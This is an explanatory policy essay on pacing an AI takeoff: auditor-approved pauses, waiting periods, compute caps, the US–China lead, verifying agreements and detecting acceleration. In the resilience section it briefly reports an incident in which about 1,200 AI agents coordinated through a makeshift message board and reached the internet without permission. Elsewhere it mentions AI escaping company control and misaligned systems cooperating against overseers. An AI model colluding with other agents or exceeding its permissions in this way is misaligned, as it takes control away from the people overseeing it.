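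One proposed slowdown would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it can't, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. The delay could be zero or last for years, depending on the evidence and how strict the auditors are, so nobody can give a figure for it like those for waits and caps.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that such a rule may act too late. Even if developers knew exactly when models would become dangerous, slowing down should start earlier because it might work less well than expected. Keeping a dangerous model out of use also doesn't stop thieves from taking the algorithms behind it. Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.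 Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and might approve dangerous models.

The AI Futures Project used to be more hopeful about this approach. In August, Lifland and colleagues called a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, their best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it would be hard to run competently. Companies would have a reason to choose safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and could move faster when the evidence was good. As an example, they suggested a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit throughout a 2.5-year takeoff would create a total existential risk of about 26%.

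### The delays beside a takeoff of 1, 2.5 or 5 years

The table gives each delay as a share of the length of takeoff. The figures for waiting periods use the delay to ASI, most of which probably comes before takeoff starts. The figures for OpenAI assume that all progress stopped during its pauses.

| Measure | Time gained | 1-year takeoff | 2.5-year takeoff | 5-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
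| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Under 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's August pause | Up to 14 days | 4% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| 15% research cap | About 1 year | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Amodei's hope | 1 to 2 years | 100–200% | 40–80% | 20–40% |

The estimates for waits and caps come from particular simulations, and the same policy could gain more or less time in a takeoff of a different length. In the three-generation example, halving the research needed for each model cuts the total time without waits from 380 days to 190, but the 60-day waits still add 60 days. A waiting period therefore adds proportionally more time when takeoff is fast.

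If takeoff lasts five years because better AI barely speeds up research, a company loses almost nothing by using the previous model for 60 days, so the wait gains much less than 126 days. Even then, a cap could gain many months if research depends heavily on chips.

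## Can one country or company slow down while others race?

A leader that slows down alone can lose only as much time as its lead before a rival catches up. If the United States is six months ahead of China and stops AI research for six months, China catches up. If the United States stops for longer, China takes the lead, though AI progress worldwide might still slow because Chinese companies have fewer chips.

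Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the United States might gain around six months by pausing alone. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A single company has much less room to slow down. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's best model scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which put Google less than three months behind. A company in that position can accept a delay like Anthropic's 14-day waiting period without falling far behind, but a delay of a year would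 have to bind its American competitors as well.

### How long is the American lead?

Researchers usually measure a lead in months by taking the best trailing model's score and finding when a leading model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grew because a month passed without a better open-weight release.

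Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats the institute's July estimate for hacking ability. Most of these comparisons are between open-weight and closed models, which is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

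| Comparison | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American | Epoch Capabilities Index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Task length, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
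| Open-weight behind closed | Cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Open-weight behind closed | Hacking ability, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | UK AISI |

A lag in months depends on both the difference in ability and the pace of progress. In Mozilla's comparison, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. That ratio amounts to a lag of 4.4 months if task lengths double every 5.5 months, as Mozilla found for closed models, but 2.9 months at METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

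Test scores can give very different impressions of how far American AI models lead Chinese ones. Business Today (2026) reported that in March the top American model led by 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index, which concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". But when the British and American governments tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026). None of these figures directly measures skill at AI research, which matters most for takeoff.

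They also cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the true American lead is longer than it looks.

American companies' lead seems most likely to be three to seven months, and even a mild slowdown that bound only them could use it up. The 60-day waiting period delays ASI by about 126 days in Gould and Bostock's simulations, longer than the 93-day lead in Raschka's comparison. Amodei hopes for an "extra year or two", which is roughly two to eight times the lead.

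### What six months is worth

At the recent pace, six months of progress adds 7 points on Epoch's index, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lead of that size is useful but hardly decisive.

During takeoff, the same six-month lead could matter much more. Suppose that two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and that getting from TED-AI to ASI takes a thousandfold gain in software efficiency. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the follower's. "Accelerating" means that ε, the exponent in the growth equation, is 0.39.

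| Length of takeoff | Progress | Leader's advantage six months into takeoff | Leader's advantage on reaching ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Steady | 32 times | 32 times |
| 1 year | Accelerating | 5 times | 200 times |
| 5 years | Steady | 2 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | Accelerating | 1.3 times | 9 times |

In the accelerating one-year takeoff, the follower's software has improved only fivefold since expert level when the leader reaches ASI. In the steady five-year takeoff, the follower has covered nine-tenths of the distance from expert level to ASI by then.

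A six-month pause is more valuable when takeoff is fast, but the leader also stands to lose much more by pausing. It might give up a 200-fold advantage, or hand one to its rival if it pauses for too long. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has a stronger motive to race.

It also has a stronger motive to agree. The uncertainty in the measured lead is about as large as the lead itself, so neither side can be sure of winning, and the loser could be almost helpless. The side that is behind might also act before it loses. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which introduces the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that a country about to gain superintelligent AI would create a national security emergency for its rivals, which might threaten sabotage rather than give up power. Mazarr, in *Promoting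 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Winning is also worth less if the winner can't control its own AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a game-theory model of the race and finds that adding shared dangers to the model, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

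### Copying, theft and chips

The lead lasts only as long as rivals have to develop the same abilities themselves. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. A spy who stole a model's weights would get all of its abilities at once. Stolen training methods could be more useful in the long run, because a rival with its own chips could also use them to build the next model. A company that pauses while holding a powerful, poorly guarded model could lose its lead to a rival that copies or steals it.

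The same report says that a six-month lead can no longer be assumed safe in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is a Chinese open-weight model that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only a month shorter than the assumed lead. It is more worrying that people can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model for a few thousand dollars, so once an open-weight model catches up, anyone who can afford to run it has the same capabilities.

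Having more chips may protect the lead better than secrecy does. Of the AI computing power installed since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the pace of research were proportional to the number of chips, a takeoff that took one year with all of America's chips would take about seven with China's. But competing companies split the American chips and use many of them to serve customers, so the real difference is probably smaller.

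Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh as many chips, which is also odd. If they did this mainly by copying, they would slow down once American companies stopped releasing better models, and an American pause would gain more time than the measured lead. The pause would gain no more than that lead if Chinese companies kept up through more efficient research. The House committees favour copying as the explanation, though they were also making a case against Chinese AI.

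Export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, work better against a slow takeoff. Bogaart and colleagues report that annual additions of AI computing capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total would otherwise grow at that rate, cutting off its entire supply of new chips at the start of a one-year takeoff would leave it with 40% of the chips it would otherwise have had at the end. With a five-year takeoff, it would have 1%.

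### Race, pause or keep every option open

Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and he also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

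These objections are stronger the longer takeoff lasts. In a five-year takeoff, a six-month lead probably wouldn't outweigh everything else, so the race argument is weak. In a one-year takeoff it might, and Amodei's fear of coming second is much more reasonable. But companies would then have little time to make sure they could control what they were building, so coming first would be more dangerous too.

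The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland explains that the project thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. It has published or endorsed three plans:

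- **Plan A**, from *AI 2040*, is a deal to develop AI slowly together. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.
- **Plan S**, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, halts progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, potentially for decades.
- **Plan B** is the fallback if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. The United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

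Plan A, as the AI Futures Project describes it, deliberately gives up the lead by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. This leaves few secrets to steal, and each country can see what the others are doing. But anyone with enough hidden chips could use the published methods, so the plan depends heavily on finding those chips.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommend committing to none of these plans yet. Under their "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, the United States would keep its options open by investing now in AI safety, tools for verifying agreements and emergency plans. The researchers list seven possible strategies, from a verifiable global moratorium to unrestricted acceleration. The choice among them depends on uncertainties such as how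 close the danger is and whether one country could gain a decisive advantage.

This advice makes sense for verification tools, because almost any agreement would need them, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop waiting. A government facing a five-year takeoff can learn a lot before choosing, but in a one-year takeoff some options would disappear within months. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), instead recommends concentrating on avoiding disaster whatever course the race takes, without trying to win it or restrict its pace.

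### What would an agreement have to verify?

Plan S shows how much inspectors would have to check. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Governments would have to find existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would have physical access and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

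Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^24 calculations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, too few to require approval. The draft therefore also restricts research on better AI methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues think is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

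Research is still much harder to monitor than a data centre. A secret project is also more dangerous if takeoff is fast, because if it could go from expert level to ASI in nine months, inspectors would have to find it and governments would have to act well before the nine months were up. Because Plan S lets countries keep their chips, Scher and colleagues admit that a country might build ASI quickly if it openly broke the agreement. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more to the time that would take, but people would lose many of the benefits of existing AI.

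### Would China agree?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while expressing concern about them. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' upcoming meeting. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This shows that the two governments can cooperate on AI safety, but a hotline doesn't require either to slow down.

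China's industrial policy, by contrast, suggests that its government would give up a lot by accepting a halt, because it is paying to spread Chinese models around the world. The House committees report that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state investment funds help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

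Distrust is another obstacle. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates into Chinese an American think tank's report on the security risks of Chinese AI, and the Chinese editors write in an introduction that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. Readers who believe this would probably see an American request to inspect Chinese data centres the same way. American politicians are suspicious too. The House committees' chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei, which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks.

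Export controls add to the distrust, but they also give the United States something to offer. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting countries to an agreement by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept a halt.

An American pause of the kind the AI Futures Project wants would test China's intentions more directly than a hotline does. But it would shrink the American lead while the talks went on. If that lead were three to seven months, two months of talks would use up about 30% to 70% of it.

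## Can a pause wait until a fast takeoff is visible?

A government that doesn't know how long takeoff will last could pause AI development now, prepare now and pause when an agreed warning sign appears, or rely on society to adapt without a pause. The table shows how each choice could go wrong.

| Policy | If takeoff lasts one year | If takeoff lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | The pause may end before takeoff starts, leaving no extra time with expert-level AI | People give up benefits to gain time they would have had anyway, and support for pausing may run out |
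| Prepare now, pause at a trigger | Officials may notice too late, or argue about the evidence until takeoff is over | A false alarm may set off a needless pause, or a government may abuse powers that sit unused for years |
| Adapt without a pause | Laws and defences arrive after the AI they were meant for, and nobody can stop it | Adaptation has time to work, but nobody can halt development if a serious alignment problem appears |

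Mowshowitz argues that a good plan can't need more time than 2027 may allow, and must have a fallback in case events take longer. Preparing now seems the natural way to meet both requirements. Lifland and colleagues report that in late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing. But a pause that waits for a trigger helps only if someone notices takeoff early enough to act.

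### How soon could anyone tell?

Accelerating growth looks much like steady exponential growth at first. If software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months and then again in 3.4, progress may be speeding up, or researchers may just have been lucky.

Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating growth from steady growth. In their model, ideas arrive at random times and each raises software efficiency by the same percentage. The average wait between ideas stays the same if growth is steady and gets shorter with each idea if growth is accelerating. The observer sees every idea and knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. After a set number of ideas, the observer decides once which kind of growth it is, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

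Whether a pause can wait depends on the size of the ideas that drive AI progress. If progress comes from many small ideas, luck in finding them averages out and acceleration shows up early, but if it comes from a few large ones, observers have to wait through most of the takeoff to collect enough evidence.

Suppose that each idea doubles efficiency, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, and ε is 0.39. The observer then needs nine ideas to decide, which take 17.3 months on average. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite about 1.7 months later. The thousandfold gain from the earlier examples takes only one more doubling, or about 12 days. If each idea instead adds just 1%, the observer can decide after 6.6 months, with about ten months left. AI research has produced many small improvements and an occasional large one, such as the transformer, so the real case is probably somewhere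 in between.

Real observers would have a harder job because they see benchmark scores and model releases instead of individual ideas, and they don't know the exact starting pace. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that not knowing the pace would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough to detect it.

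Officials would also check repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and officials run it every month for two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%, assuming independent results. Real monthly results would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. On the other hand, the model leaves out what officials could learn by interviewing researchers about how much of the work AI is doing.

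A slow response may have to start long before the test produces a result. If a response takes twelve months and must be ready in time in 95% of cases, it has to begin while efficiency takes at least 5.6 months to double. If the doubling time is already 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, it is too late to begin then. If it starts at about 7.6 months, the slower pace that Ho and Whitfill estimated, the response has to begin before the second doubling is complete, but the test needs nine doublings.

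A government can't safely assume that takeoff will be short, either. Li and colleagues also tried a wide range of values for r, the returns to research, and found a 26% chance that progress never accelerates. If it does accelerate, they found a 15% chance that the explosion takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

### From the first sign to a working law

Anthropic's recent acceleration shows how slowly evidence can reach the public. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025 but published its assessment in November 2026, about thirteen months later. If a one-year takeoff had started that October, it would have ended before METR published.

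GovAI notes that much of the relevant data exists only inside AI companies, because they use new systems internally first. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to report. GovAI suggests standard reports to governments and auditors on measures such as the share of research contributions that come from AI. California has a transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that a year after the law passed, the state still had choices to make about implementing it.

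Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on 4 June. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July, which *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Six months after the draft, the bill was still not law. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

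*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it could miss a takeoff inside a company before any release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

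Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. If TED-AI arrived at the end of 2027 and takeoff lasted a year, ASI would arrive that same month. The act's emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes them as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A model that rapidly improves its successors might not meet that description until late in takeoff.

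Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would halt advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November article in the magazine *Reason*. The halt wouldn't wait for anyone to detect a takeoff, though officials would still have to judge which systems had those traits. The bill had not become law by early December. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

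California may move sooner. SB 27, introduced on 7 December, would limit the share of their computing power that the largest developers can use for AI research and development, and would make them wait before using new models for it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that both rules would start to take effect on 1 April 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB* but says he wouldn't have a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. His change of mind suggests that strong evidence can win support for a slowdown, as a trigger policy assumes.

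| Delay | Length | Share of a 1-year takeoff | Share of a 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from draft to introduction | 7 weeks | 13% | 1% |
| METR's assessment, from arrival to publication | About 3 months | 25% | 3% |
| SB 27, from introduction to planned start | Under 4 months | 32% | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, from draft to early December, still not law | 6 months | 50% | 5% |
| Anthropic's acceleration, from start to METR's report | About 13 months | 108% | 11% |
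| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures starting | 18 months | 150% | 15% |

A government that does nothing until a warning sign appears would then need three months to gather evidence, at least six to pass a law and another 18 before most of the rules apply. The total is at least 27 months. That is more than twice as long as a one-year takeoff and nearly as long as a 2.5-year one, but less than a quarter of a ten-year one. If the government already has the power to order a halt, most of the remaining delay is the three months of evidence-gathering, which regular reporting could shorten.

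### What evidence would justify a pause?

Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform society over decades, discussed this in 2025 with Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that change could come within a few years. Cotra asked whether, if a randomised trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox, he would support a pause until society had better defences.

Narayanan said he would rather control the other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for biological materials. He called a pause one of the least effective remedies. When Cotra pressed him, he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the trial was convincing and if open-weight models were well behind the best ones, since attackers could otherwise use those instead. Open-weight models are now only about three to seven months behind, so the second condition would be hard to meet.

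Cotra then asked Narayanan what he would think if companies were letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He also supported rules that would reveal whether it was happening. Anthropic reports that Claude leads a growing share of its AI research, which is some evidence of this kind, but only in one of the many fields Cotra's scenario covered.

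Narayanan and Cotra largely agree on what to watch for but disagree about how much time would be left after seeing it. Narayanan expects gradual progress and thinks good measurement would give plenty of warning. He compares making costly preparations without a measurable warning sign to preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. Cotra worries that companies will concentrate on automating their own research, so that outsiders see little until AI is already far more capable. If she is right, the evidence Narayanan asked for might come too late to act on.

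### Resilience instead of a pause

Narayanan has since made a broader case with Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming it leads to superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They want institutions to reform and consider society's resilience to harm the most neglected defence.

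In the discussion with Cotra, Narayanan preferred resilience because a safeguard that keeps dangerous AI out of the world can fail all at once, leaving people with no practice in dealing with it. He argued that if weaker models spread first, people can build up defences against them. Cotra objected that misaligned AI systems might cooperate with one another, in which case people couldn't rely on some of them to guard against the rest.

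GovAI's September warning, whose authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, expresses much less confidence that society could keep up. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at AI speed, but a biological virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," the paper warns. In *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reports that the authors also consider an explosion far from certain. They don't call for an immediate pause, but they want governments to prepare in advance and act as evidence emerges.

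Organisations' slowness to change is a good reason to expect AI's economic benefits to take time, but it offers less protection against an AI that acts without waiting to be adopted. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. Their attacks didn't require hospitals or banks to change how they worked.

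Resilience is still worth funding, whichever policy a government chooses. Better security and medical countermeasures would help during a one-year takeoff if people built them beforehand, and would remain useful if takeoff lasted ten years. They would not solve the problem of aligning an AI far more capable than its overseers.

### The costs of pausing too early

The greatest harm from a pause may be lost benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, left biology for AI because he came to think AI would be the most effective way to speed up medical research. He also expects large benefits for science and poverty reduction. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If much stronger AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about three million more deaths.

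That figure is only an illustration, and people could keep using existing AI during a pause. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, hospitals and companies will need years to make full use of the models they already have. A short pause would then delay fewer benefits than its opponents fear.

An early pause also uses up political support. If nothing terrible happens, voters can't easily tell whether the pause prevented a disaster or was never needed. Narayanan warned Cotra that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed action against risks that many people consider speculative. A government that has lost public trust this way may be unable to pause again when the evidence is much stronger. GovAI also warns that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

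The pause might also expire too soon. Suppose TED-AI would otherwise arrive in January 2029, but a government stops all AI progress for two years starting in January 2027. TED-AI would then arrive in January 2031. The pause wouldn't lengthen the takeoff, and might shorten it if unused chips had piled up. The government would gain two years to pass laws and develop ways to verify agreements, but researchers would get no extra time with expert-level AI.

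### The costs of pausing too late

A government can easily overestimate how much time is left in a takeoff. In an accelerating one-year takeoff with ε at 0.39, software becomes about 22 times as efficient in the first nine months. That is less than half of the way to a thousandfold gain on a logarithmic scale, but the rest takes only three months. If officials decided to stop at that point and needed three months to act, ASI would already exist by the time they acted.

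Even a successful halt would leave existing models in place. A company might then have AI far beyond expert level. A spy could steal it, or it could escape the company's control. The pause would have to last until such systems were made safe, and a small violation might be enough to reach ASI.

Researchers would also be less prepared to use the time a pause gave them. GovAI warns that people could lose the expertise to find and fix problems as AI takes over more of the research. Governments might lose the ability to impose a pause, because checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else.

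A government can end an unnecessary pause, but it may be unable to undo a takeoff that has gone wrong. This favours acting early if the risk is substantial, but it isn't decisive for someone who thinks the risk is small, as in the break-even example. A pause also does permanent harm, because people die waiting for cures that it delays.

### Limits that tighten as AI improves

A government could rely less on a single trigger by setting limits that tighten automatically. Li and colleagues calculate the effect of moving a growing share of companies' AI workforce from capabilities research to other work, such as safety. With their central values, progress stays exponential instead of exploding if that share reaches 47% by the time AI is ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable. If the share stays constant, the explosion still happens, but later.

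Officials wouldn't have to prove that growth was accelerating before such a rule took effect. They would still have to measure capability and check that companies complied. The shares also depend on the returns to research, which nobody knows precisely. SB 27 would allow something similar, since the government could change its limits over time.

Preventing an explosion doesn't guarantee that safety research keeps up. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, capability grows exponentially and nearly all of the AI workforce eventually does oversight work, but oversight still falls further behind because the returns to oversight research are too low.
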